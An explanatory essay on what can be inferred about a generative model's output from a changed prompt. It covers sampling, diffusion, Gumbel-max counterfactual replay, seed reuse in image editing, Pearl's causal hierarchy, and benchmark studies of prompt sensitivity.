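# Can we trust claims about what a black-box generative model would produce from a changed input?

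## What the question asks, and how these models generate

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data after training on many examples. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, produce text, and image generators, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. People who work with these systems often make claims about what a model would have produced from a different prompt, one they haven't tried. An input-output conditional is a claim that a given input would lead the model to a certain output or kind of output. People can rarely check such claims by following the computation, because the model is a black box to them. They can see its inputs and outputs, but the workings in between are either inaccessible or beyond anyone's understanding.

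Suppose someone types "a butterfly among flowers" into an image generator and gets a butterfly among flowers. What would the model have produced if the prompt had put the butterfly in a bee's hive? *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) reports that the result is often a butterfly on a flower, and attributes this to the model's learned association between butterflies and flowers. The obvious answer, a butterfly in a hive, is therefore often wrong. How wrong it is depends on what the question means, and it could mean at least four things.

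The question may be about what a system produces from a prompt that anyone can run, such as the hive prompt. Image generators give a different picture each time, so answering it means running the prompt many times and counting how many pictures show a flower and how many show a hive. The prompt-level conditional is the distribution of outputs that a complete system gives for a particular prompt. Anyone can estimate it this way without knowing how the model works.

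Or the question may be about the picture already on the screen, which came from one run with one set of random choices made by the computer. The same-run counterfactual is what that run would have produced if the words had been different but the random choices had been the same. Entering the hive prompt in a new run doesn't obviously answer this question, because the computer makes new random choices.

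A developer might want a broader claim, such as that the model puts butterflies on flowers whatever surroundings the prompt describes. That claim covers butterflies in submarines, on glaciers and in hives drawn in charcoal. Nobody has run or will run most of these prompts. Many are also out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that inputs of their kind were rare or absent in the examples used to train or test the model.

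Finally, the question may be about the scene rather than the picture. If a butterfly were in a hive, what else would be there? There would presumably be bees and wax, and not much light. A trained model may represent the fact that hives go with bees and still produce the flower. A learned correlation is a statistical association of this kind, which the trained model represents whether or not a prompt brings it out. The picture is weak evidence for or against such a correlation.

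Testers and auditors rely on input-output conditionals when they try a sample of prompts and draw conclusions about the rest. So does anyone who edits an image by changing one word of the prompt and expects the rest of the image to stay the same. Other people use a model to predict what customers or patients would do if something changed. They need the conditional to hold for the situation the prompt describes as well as for its wording.

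### How a language model produces text

A language model performs one small operation over and over. The text so far goes in as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Out comes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

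Here zᵢ is the score of token i, k is the size of the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or the operator sets. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-support program has the text "refund order please" in front of it and only four possible tokens to continue with. The scores stay the same throughout, and only the temperature changes:

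| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually take the top-scoring token every time.

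At any positive temperature, the program picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. It lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. If the number is 0.70, the program escalates the case at temperature 1, because the first stretch ends at 0.637 and the second at 0.839. At temperature 0.5, the first stretch ends at 0.869, so with the same number the program looks up the order.

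These numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random for practical purposes. A random seed sets its starting state. A run repeats exactly if it uses the same seed, weights (the numbers inside the model that training has adjusted), text and settings, and the same arithmetic on the same hardware. In commercial services, the last condition often isn't met. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the way a provider groups requests for processing can slightly shift the probabilities before any draw, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent this.

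Because each chosen token joins the text, one early draw can send everything after it down a different road. The probability of a whole output y given a prompt x, which mathematicians write P(y|x), is therefore a product of one factor per token:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) · P(y₂|x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Large Language Models*, a mathematical treatment from 2026, confirms that sampling tokens one at a time in this way is equivalent to sampling exactly from the distribution over whole outputs. The prompt-level conditional can therefore be written as P(y|x), provided that x includes everything the model receives and the settings stay fixed. Beckers's *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* effectively treats the same model at two temperature settings as two different models.

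Nobody can write this distribution out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only twenty tokens. There are as many possible twenty-token prompts, so nobody can settle a claim about all of them by trying each one.

### How a diffusion model produces an image

Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and FLUX are diffusion models, and they work quite differently. Training starts from pairs of images and captions. The developers' software mixes random noise into each image in varying amounts, following a recipe that *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out and that comes, in simplified notation, to this:

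noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

The picture is almost intact when a is near 1 and almost gone when a is near 0. A neural network takes the noisy image and the caption and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted and real noise, over very many images and noise levels.

To predict the noise well, the network has to learn a good deal about what images with such captions tend to look like. What it learns depends on the training distribution, meaning the range of examples it was trained on and how often each kind appears. If nearly every butterfly in the training photographs sits on a flower, a faint butterfly shape in the noise is a good sign of petals nearby.

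Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with an array of pure noise, determined by a random seed. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the array and the program removes some of it. Huberman and colleagues used 50 steps per image. Every step changes the whole array, whereas in a language model each token is final as soon as the program has drawn it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the progression as coarse-to-fine, with loose structure appearing first and detail later.

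The prompt affects every denoising step. A text encoder, itself a neural network, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. Each region of the half-finished image takes in information from those vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention, which changes the predicted noise. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes two refinements that most modern systems share. First, they usually denoise a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into a full picture at the end. Second, they can compute the noise prediction both with and without the prompt and combine the two to strengthen the prompt's influence. This second technique, called guidance, makes the generator follow the prompt more strongly than its learned distribution would, so the output is no longer a plain sample of what the model learned.

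Nothing in this procedure contains a line of code about butterflies or hives. If the model keeps track of such things as whether a scene is indoors or what time of day it is, it does so through latent variables, quantities that are not given in the data but that a model may represent internally or infer. (Papers on diffusion also use the word for the noisy array itself, as *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) does, which is a pity.)

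Some sampling methods add fresh noise at every step. Others are deterministic after the start, so the starting noise, the prompt and the settings together determine the picture. Either way, the seed strongly affects the result. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, that identified which seed had produced a finished image with over 99.9% accuracy. Certain seeds consistently gave greyscale images, large areas of sky, or borders around the picture, and seeds also affected where objects appeared and how large they were. So someone comparing one flower picture with one hive picture, made from different seeds, can't tell how much of the difference comes from the changed words. Fixing the seed helps a lot, though Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide for users of a popular diffusion-model library, warns that even an identical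 seed doesn't guarantee an identical result.

### Access and understanding

People use "black box" for two rather different problems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes functions that are proprietary from functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend.

A user lacks access when they have only an interface to the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, as ChatGPT does in a browser. The hidden procedure can include filters, web search, an undisclosed way of choosing tokens, and a system prompt, which is text that the provider puts before the user's own. A user who types x therefore doesn't know what the language model inside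 the system receives. Repeated runs show how the whole system responds, but not which part of it is responsible. The system can also change, so a claim about what it would output for a given input could become false while the product name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, on which the March and June 2023 releases scored as much as 60% apart.

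Open weights solve much of this. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, keep one version of it forever, read the exact probability of every possible next token, and repeat an experiment under controlled conditions. FLUX.1 [dev], the main image generator in Huberman and colleagues' experiments, has open weights.

A downloaded model is still opaque, because it consists of billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they don't understand the mechanisms it produces. Their example is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers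 worked this out only afterwards, even though they had access to every weight from the start. Similarly, a company that keeps its model closed has full access to it but largely doesn't understand how it works.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals with it. In the butterfly example, someone who understood FLUX in this sense could say what the hive prompt would produce without running it. Anyone else would have to run it or extrapolate from similar prompts.

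### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

Aspirin can illustrate the difference between correlation, intervention and counterfactuals. In an office, people who have just taken an aspirin are more likely to have a headache than people who haven't. This is a correlation, meaning that the two things occur together more often than they would by chance. It holds even though aspirin relieves headaches, because people take aspirin when they have a headache. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. For example, researchers could toss a coin for each person with a headache to decide whether to give them aspirin or a sugar pill, then compare how many recover in each group. A counterfactual concerns how a case that is already over would have turned out if something had been different. If Ann took an aspirin at noon and her headache was gone by one o'clock,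 a counterfactual question is whether it would have gone without the aspirin. The coin-toss trial can't settle this, because some people recover on sugar pills and Ann may be like them.

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note by Judea Pearl, ranks the three in this order and writes the effect of an intervention as P(y|do(x)) to distinguish it from P(y|x), which describes observation alone. Evidence from a lower layer doesn't in general answer questions at a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) makes the stronger claim that data from one layer almost always leave the answers at higher layers undetermined.

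Typing a prompt is an intervention, since the user sets the input from outside. For a prompt that somebody runs under fixed conditions, P(y|x) and P(y|do(x)) are therefore equal, and repeated runs measure the effect of the words. But the user has intervened only on the words, and has not put a real butterfly into a hive. What the model has learned about butterflies and hives comes from correlations in photographs and captions, which partly reflect where photographers look for butterflies.

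Like the question about Ann's headache, the same-run question is about how one finished event would have gone under a condition that didn't hold. Researchers disagree about whether a fresh run on the new prompt can answer it. Beckers holds that it can for language models, while others insist on replaying the original random draws.

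## Running the model again and replaying the same run

Suppose a language model answered prompt x with output y, and someone wants to know what it would have answered if the prompt had been x* instead. Beckers defends the lazy-sounding reply, which is to type x* and see, many times over if the answers vary. With asterisks marking the imagined case, his claim is:

P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*)

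The left side takes into account that x actually led to y and the right side does not, so on his view the actual output gives no information about what x* would have produced. He calls this the simple semantics. If he is right, a question about one finished run has the same answer as a question about the prompt in general, and anyone who can prompt the model can estimate it. Everyone accepts this at temperature zero, where the output is a function of the prompt, so the dispute is about models that choose tokens at random.

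### Why a fresh run might be enough

In Pearl's standard treatment, a causal model is a set of equations. Each equation determines one variable from its causes and a hidden noise term, so anyone who knew all the noise terms could work out everything else. To compute a counterfactual, we infer the noise from what happened, change the cause, and recompute with the same noise. If we knew enough about Ann, we could answer the counterfactual question about her headache this way.

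In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) drops the assumption that a variable's causes and noise together determine its value. His equations can allow several values, each with a probability. In the imagined world, a variable still keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them changes, the variable's value is drawn again according to those probabilities.

In a language model, the direct causes of each token are all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt. If one word of the prompt changes, every output token has different causes, so the model samples the entire output again and nothing carries over from the actual run. This is essentially the proof of the simple semantics. The proof wouldn't work for a system in which each state depends only on the state just before it, because a changed history could lead back to a state that the actual run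 passed through.

One objection to treating the draw as random is that computers use pseudo-random number generators, so the number that picked the first token would have been the same whatever the user typed. Beckers calls the reading that includes the generator the literal one. His example is a program that takes its seed from the clock. On the literal reading, what the model would have produced from x* on Tuesday may be entirely different from what it would have produced on Wednesday, although the day is irrelevant to people asking about the model. He prefers to treat the draw as ideally random, as computer scientists usually do when they define what a probabilistic program means.

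This is a good reason not to care about the literal answer, but that answer still exists. Someone who runs an open-weight model and records the seed can reuse it with x* and see what the program would have printed, provided the arithmetic repeats exactly. Users of a commercial service usually can't do this.

### Replaying the noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, want the original randomness back. Both teams change how the program draws tokens. In place of one random number per token, the program generates one for every entry v in the vocabulary, transforms it, adds it to that entry's score, and takes the highest total:

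chosen token = the v with the largest zᵥ/T + gᵥ, where gᵥ = −log(−log uᵥ)

Each uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the transformed numbers gᵥ follow a Gumbel distribution. This procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, picks each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. All the randomness comes from a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the prompt, so the program can replay a run with a new prompt. It keeps the list, computes new scores from the new prompt, and again takes the highest total at each position.

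The two teams get the list in different ways. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, because they often change a word halfway through an answer and let the model continue from there. If they restarted the generator from its seed at that point, it would use the first token's random numbers for a later token. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose noise nobody recorded. At each position, their algorithm draws a plausible winning total for the token in the text, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts each token's score from its total to get noise values that would have produced exactly that text. Many other sets of values would have produced it too, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals.

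In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything when she touches the gold. Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh randomness, the story departed from the original within a few words and ended with a vanishing sea goddess. With the random noise from the original run, it followed the original word for word through the search for the island, but then Maeve got her lost love back. Across 4,000 altered answers, replayed continuations needed fewer edits on average than fresh ones to match the original.

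### The same probabilities, two answers

Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, A and B. Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 under prompt x, and 0.5 each under the changed prompt x*. Someone ran x and got A. How likely is it that x* would have given A?

Under the simple semantics, the answer is 0.5, because that is how often x* gives A.

For the Gumbel method, we can use log probabilities as scores. Under x, A's score is higher by log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41, so the model outputs A unless B's noise exceeds A's by more than that. Under x*, the scores are equal, so the model outputs A only if A's noise is larger. The output therefore switches from A to B when B's noise exceeds A's by less than 0.41, which happens with probability 0.1. A run gives A under x with probability 0.6 and under both inputs with probability 0.5, so a run that gave A under x would still give A under x* with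 probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

To see whether an experiment could settle which is right, suppose we have 1,000 runs on x and ask what each would have produced on x*. The table adds a contrived program that uses one random number u between 0 and 1. It outputs A under x when u is below 0.6, and A under x* when u is 0.5 or more. The numbers in the table are averages.

| How the program draws | A stays A | A becomes B | B becomes A | B stays B |
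|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new draw for each prompt | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| The same Gumbel noise for both | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| The perverse program | 100 | 500 | 400 | 0 |

Every row has 600 As under x and 500 under x*, so someone who sees only prompts and outputs will collect the same statistics from all three programs, however often they run each prompt. But the chance that this particular A would have stayed an A under x* is 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17, depending on the program. More data won't help, because the programs differ only in how they pair runs under x with runs under x*, and no single run receives both prompts.

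Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, made this point about medical decisions before anyone applied it to language models. They found that even when the probability of each outcome under each treatment is known, several causal models fit equally well and disagree about whether a particular patient would have lived under a different treatment. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the same holds for their method. The figure of 0.83 therefore describes a run only if the software drew its tokens with Gumbel noise. If it used another sampling method, the figure describes a substitute program rather than the model that was run.

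### When it helps to favour the original output

Why choose Gumbel noise, then? The main reason is a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If the run gave A, the replay may switch to B only if B's probability has grown by a larger factor than A's:

P(B|x*) / P(B|x) > P(A|x*) / P(A|x)

In the example, B's probability grows by a factor of 1.25 and A's falls to 0.83 of its original value, so a switch from A to B is possible. If x* had instead raised A to 0.7 and lowered B to 0.3, a stable replay would have to give A again, but under the simple semantics B would still have a 0.3 chance.

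Without stability, replays can look arbitrary. With ordinary sampling, the result depends on the order in which the program lists the tokens, which should have no bearing on an answer about a patient or a story. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, the probabilities of four outcomes change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The original run gave outcome 2, whose probability stays the same. If the program lists the outcomes in numerical order, the replay gives outcome 3, even though that outcome has become less likely. If the program swaps the last two, the replay gives outcome 4.

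Ravfogel and colleagues offer a further defence. If a program chooses among more than two options by adding independent noise from one common distribution to each score, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described human choice as adding noise to scores, and economists still model it that way. This precedent is respectable, but it concerns people and gives no reason to think that a given program works the same way.

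Beckers thinks stability is a bias, useful for some tasks and harmful for others, and that people who want it don't need Gumbel noise. His method removes the outputs that stability rules out and draws a fresh sample from the rest. For the run that gave A, stability rules out nothing, so the answer is still 0.5. The higher figure therefore comes from combining stability with the requirement that the same fixed noise be used for both prompts. He also gives an example with three outcomes, where the new prompt makes the actual output impossible and gives the other two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel method changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, and he sees nothing in the actual run to justify the shift.

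His recipe has its own drawback, which is that it distorts the totals over many runs. If a run gave B, stability rules out A under x*, so the recipe always gives B again. Over 1,000 runs of x, it gives 300 As and 700 Bs under x*, when the model would give 500 of each. He can reply that the bias is deliberate and is supposed to distort the totals, but anyone who adds up these answers to learn how the model behaves will get the wrong result. The simple semantics and the Gumbel method don't have this problem.

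The bias is useful in teaching, for example. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) takes a student's essay, infers noise under which a language model would have written it, and replays that noise with a prompt that asks for a better mark. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the noise counts. The aim is a better essay that the student can still recognise as their own. On one set of school summaries, the revisions received the intended mark much more reliably than those of three rival methods, although one rival stayed closer to the original wording. The inferred noise is only a modelling device, because the student did not write the essay by random sampling.

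Beckers thinks the bias harms explanation. One popular way to explain an output is to look for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output, and a method that favors the original output will hide such changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level replays of this kind always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared, as they did for A. I think that is a fair warning about the method, but fresh runs can mislead in the other direction. In the example, x gives B in 40% of fresh runs and x* gives B in 50%, so the effect of the new wording could seem large to someone who looked only at the runs on x*.

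In a test for social bias, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, changed the sex in each, and had the model regenerate the later entries with the noise from the original run. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men and stayed the same or rose for most of the women, even though the two groups had identical median incomes in the original records. An auditor could use fresh runs to estimate the average effect of changing the sex, and a sound replay method would give the same average. But the claim that most individuals' incomes would have stayed the same or moved in one direction depends on how the method pairs the runs.

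### Replaying a run in an edited model

The same noise can also be replayed through an edited model to check what the edit changed. Developers sometimes edit a trained model to correct one fact or shift one behavior, hoping to leave everything else the same. Comparing fresh outputs from before and after the edit is a poor check, because fresh outputs differ even without an edit. With replayed noise, an unedited model reproduces its text exactly, so any difference must come from the edit.

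Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test several kinds of edit on two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. One technique, MEMIT, changed a few weights so that GPT2-XL would place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity as it runs, pushed models towards truthfulness or towards writing about women. They also compared LLaMA3-8b with the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens, inferred the noise, and replayed it in the edited model. These sentences were almost unrelated to the edits, so a clean edit would have left them unchanged.

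None of the edits changed only what it was meant to change. MEMIT did best, but it still changed the sentences by 10–15%, measured in character edits. The original model placed a moth in Mexico and Central America, but after the edit about koalas, it placed the moth in Switzerland and Italy. In sentences about the Louvre itself, the edit changed more than the city. In one of them, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

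The moth is good evidence that the edit leaked, since the replay could not have departed from the original unless some probability had changed. The percentages are weaker evidence of how large the leak was, because a tiny shift in probability can change one token, which alters the input for every later token and can rewrite the rest of the sentence. Among 75 sentences that originally put the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% moved it to Rome in the replay and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% is not the rate at which the edited model says Paris, because the researchers selected sentences that said Paris, the replay favours whatever the original said, and some prompts already contained the word.

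### The same seed with different words

Replaying a run is easier with an image generator that adds no new noise after the start. Anyone who can set the seed can keep it and the other settings fixed, change "among flowers" to "in a bee's hive", and see the picture that the program would have made from the new words, apart from small hardware differences. Read literally, the same-run counterfactual is this picture.

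The result of replaying a run depends on the program as well as on the distribution of pictures. Suppose a developer made the software flip the sign of every value in the starting noise whenever the prompt contains the word "hive". In this kind of noise, each value is as likely as its negative, so each kind of hive picture would turn up as often as before. But replaying the run behind a particular flower picture with "hive" in the prompt would now produce a different hive picture.

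When users change the prompt but keep the seed, the new image often differs from the original in more than the one thing they expected to change. The new words alter the predicted noise from the first denoising step, while the layout is still forming, and each later step builds on the result. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz and colleagues (2022) kept the seed from a picture of a lemon cake, asked for other kinds of cake, and got pictures whose structure had almost nothing in common with the first.

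Their remedy works on cross-attention, which brings the prompt into the image. For every word there is a map of how strongly each region of the image draws on it. The network computes the maps by comparing a list of vectors from the image, Q, with a list from the prompt, K, and then uses them to mix a second list from the prompt, V:

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), and the image receives M·V

Softmax is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, and d is the length of the vectors. The maps M largely determine where things appear in the image, and V carries what the words contribute there. Prompt-to-Prompt runs the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step it copies the maps from the old run into the new one but keeps the new run's V, so the new cake appears where the old cake was. If the user adds words instead of swapping them, it copies maps only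 for the words the two prompts share.

This resembles counterfactual stability and has the same kind of drawback. When Hertz and colleagues replaced "bicycle" with "car" in the prompt and copied the maps at every step, the result still looked like a bicycle. Stopping the copying earlier gave the new word more influence but preserved less of the old picture. The edited picture shows what the model produces when the words change but part of the network's internal activity is held at its old values. An ordinary run with the new prompt and the same seed doesn't hold that activity fixed, so its output may look nothing like the edited picture.

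Later editing systems mostly learn to edit from examples. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) used Prompt-to-Prompt to generate hundreds of thousands of before-and-after pairs, and trained a model to turn the first picture into the second when given a written instruction. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025, encodes the existing picture and feeds it to the network along with the instruction and the noisy image. The system therefore doesn't need the original seed or prompt, and can edit a photograph, which never had either. If it moves the butterfly into a hive and keeps the wings exactly as they were, that is evidence about how the editor treats that picture and instruction, but very little evidence about what the original generator would have drawn.

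## What a prompt tells a model about the world

People who change a prompt usually want to change more than its wording. In the online essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose imagines a prompt that introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes. According to Jose, a powerful enough model would not only imitate the style of a broadcast but also reflect how society had changed by then and how soon before the impact communications would fail. The prompt picks out the situations in which such a text would appear, weighted by how likely they are, and the model continues the text as it would go on in one of them.

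If that's right, people have grounds for trusting some claims about what a model would produce from an input nobody has tested. Anyone who knows what would follow a text in the world could predict what the model will write, without knowing anything about its weights.

### The camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this view in detail. It starts with a model that predicts what a camera will show next. To predict well, the model must internally represent the things in view, and also things out of view that could affect the picture later. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turned events into training data. People wrote about events and put the text online, and a company then collected the pages, filtered them and split them into tokens. For an image generator, the camera would include the photographers who chose what to photograph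 and the people who wrote the captions.

A prompt is then a piece of evidence about hidden states. If h stands for one possible state of the world, a latent variable, an ideal predictor would give output y after prompt x with probability

P(y|x) = Σₕ P(h|x) · P(y|h, x)

The first factor is how likely each state is, given that the prompt appeared. A prompt can be evidence about events earlier than those it describes, so a prompt about Tuesday can change what the model writes about Monday. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if someone discovers buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very likely already there yesterday.

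It also means the output depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose the prompt reports that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake. Both inferences are sensible, and a user who doesn't know what the model has learned can't tell which to expect.

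A prompt can't make something true in the modelled world. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief could have put a screen in front of the camera. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on what the camera shows an observation conditional, meaning that it conditions on data being seen and not on a fact about the world. Similarly, typing "New York Times" above an article doesn't condition on the newspaper having published it. Even a web address in the training data is only another observation, which somebody could have faked.

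"A butterfly in a bee's hive" is an observation of this kind, because it is a caption. It might belong to a photograph of the inside of a hive, an illustration in a children's book, or a carelessly described garden photograph with a hive at the back. In the garden photograph, the butterfly could well be on a flower. The camera view therefore allows for some flowers, but we can't use it to predict how many without estimating how often each kind of picture gets that caption. A generator could also draw the flower for a quite different reason.

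Hubinger and colleagues accept that training might produce something other than a model of this kind, such as a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with goals of its own. They warn that a model known only to have learned from a prediction task could behave arbitrarily off-distribution, because many different mechanisms predict ordinary data equally well. Their case for the camera view is that what people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor of text has to represent those surroundings. This argument is strongest for common situations. They expect a model to represent distant parts of the world less faithfully, since the extra detail would hardly improve its predictions. The same reasoning applies to hives with butterflies in them, because getting them wrong would barely increase a model's training loss.

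### Whether rewording matters less in larger models

A commenter under Jose's essay objected that it conflated telling a model that it is a very smart and helpful researcher with setting its latent state to one in which such a researcher is writing. In the notation above, the prompt gives P(y|x), while the user wants P(y|h), and the two agree only if the prompt leaves little doubt about h. The commenter also asked whether prompts that look alike to a person would produce radically different advice.

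Jose replied that an ideal model would be robust, provided that similar-looking prompts represent similar states of the world. Jose's admittedly limited experience with GPT-3 suggested that practical models depend less on phrasing as they get larger.

Some sensitivity to wording is compatible with the camera view, although it still makes a model's output harder to predict. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) gives the usual standard, that a perfect world model would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. A perfect predictor of text wouldn't meet this standard, because wording carries information about the writer. Spelling mistakes, for example, are evidence about who is writing and where, and a badly spelled question may well attract worse answers online. Stray spaces and the labels on multiple-choice options carry much less information about the writer,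 so they should matter less if the camera view is correct.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes, such as typos, extra characters and paraphrases, to six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. They recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) describes a similar test that used questions about images and varied only the prompt's format. In the table, 8B means eight billion weights.

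| Test | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, Llama 3.1: average loss of accuracy (%) | 8B: 11.45 | 70B: 5.72 |
| The same test, Qwen 3 | 4B: 4.60; 8B: 6.63 | 32B: 3.57 |
| Questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL: variation in accuracy (%) | 7B: 7.1 | 32B: 2.6 |
| The same test, Gemma-3 | smaller version: 3.9 | 27B: 5.9 |

Romanou and colleagues argue that scale doesn't remove prompt sensitivity, and their results support this. Typos and similar changes reduced performance by 6.49% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32% for GPT-5, about as much as for the small open models, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But the reduction for Llama halves between 8B and 70B, which looks more like what Jose expected. Gemma-3 shows the opposite trend. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found that, among models that score behaviour against a written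 instruction, larger ones tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase than smaller ones from the same family.

Some of the reported sensitivity to phrasing comes from poor marking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models each question in twelve phrasings. Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% when the software scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether the written answer was correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

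Results on individual questions can change a lot even when the average is steady. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers from six sets of questions, and the verdict depended on the phrasing for 27% of questions. On one set of very hard science questions, it was 48%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found something similar in four models. One phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example, and the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. A claim about what one untested prompt would produce depends on these individual changes, which the average doesn't show.

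The newest models look less sensitive to wording, though the tests are fairly easy for them. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three styles of instruction. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% in all three, which left little room for the wording to make a difference. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant difference, but their results varied too much to prove that the styles were equivalent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four recent models across 262 paraphrased questions, such as one about a watercolour and a spaniel left out in the rain. It also compared overall rates.

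Jose's reply was partly right. Larger models are often less sensitive to wording, but not in every model family, and individual answers still change. The commenter was mainly worried about open-ended advice on a problem unlike anything in the training data. None of these tests covers that case, and nobody has correct answers to score it against.

### Evidence about the author, and the effect of a change

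Sometimes wording changes the output because it is evidence about the writer. Suppose half of all authors are experts and half are novices. Experts write formally 90% of the time and are right 90% of the time. Novices write formally 10% of the time and are right 30% of the time. Among authors of the same kind, style is unrelated to accuracy.

If we find a formal text, its author is probably an expert. Formal experts make up 0.45 of all cases and formal novices 0.05, so the probability of an expert is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Then

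P(right | formal) = 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.84

For an informal text, the same calculation gives 0.36. But if an editor makes everyone write formally, half of the formal texts come from novices:

P(right | do(formal)) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.60

If a language model has learned these patterns perfectly and a user gives it a formal opening, it will continue as the author of such a text would and be right 84% of the time. The user has intervened on the model's input, and 0.84 is a true prompt-level conditional, but it is not how often people would be right if they wrote more formally. A company that compared formal and informal prompts to decide whether its staff needed a style guide would see a gap of 48 percentage points, even though the guide would not make anyone more accurate.

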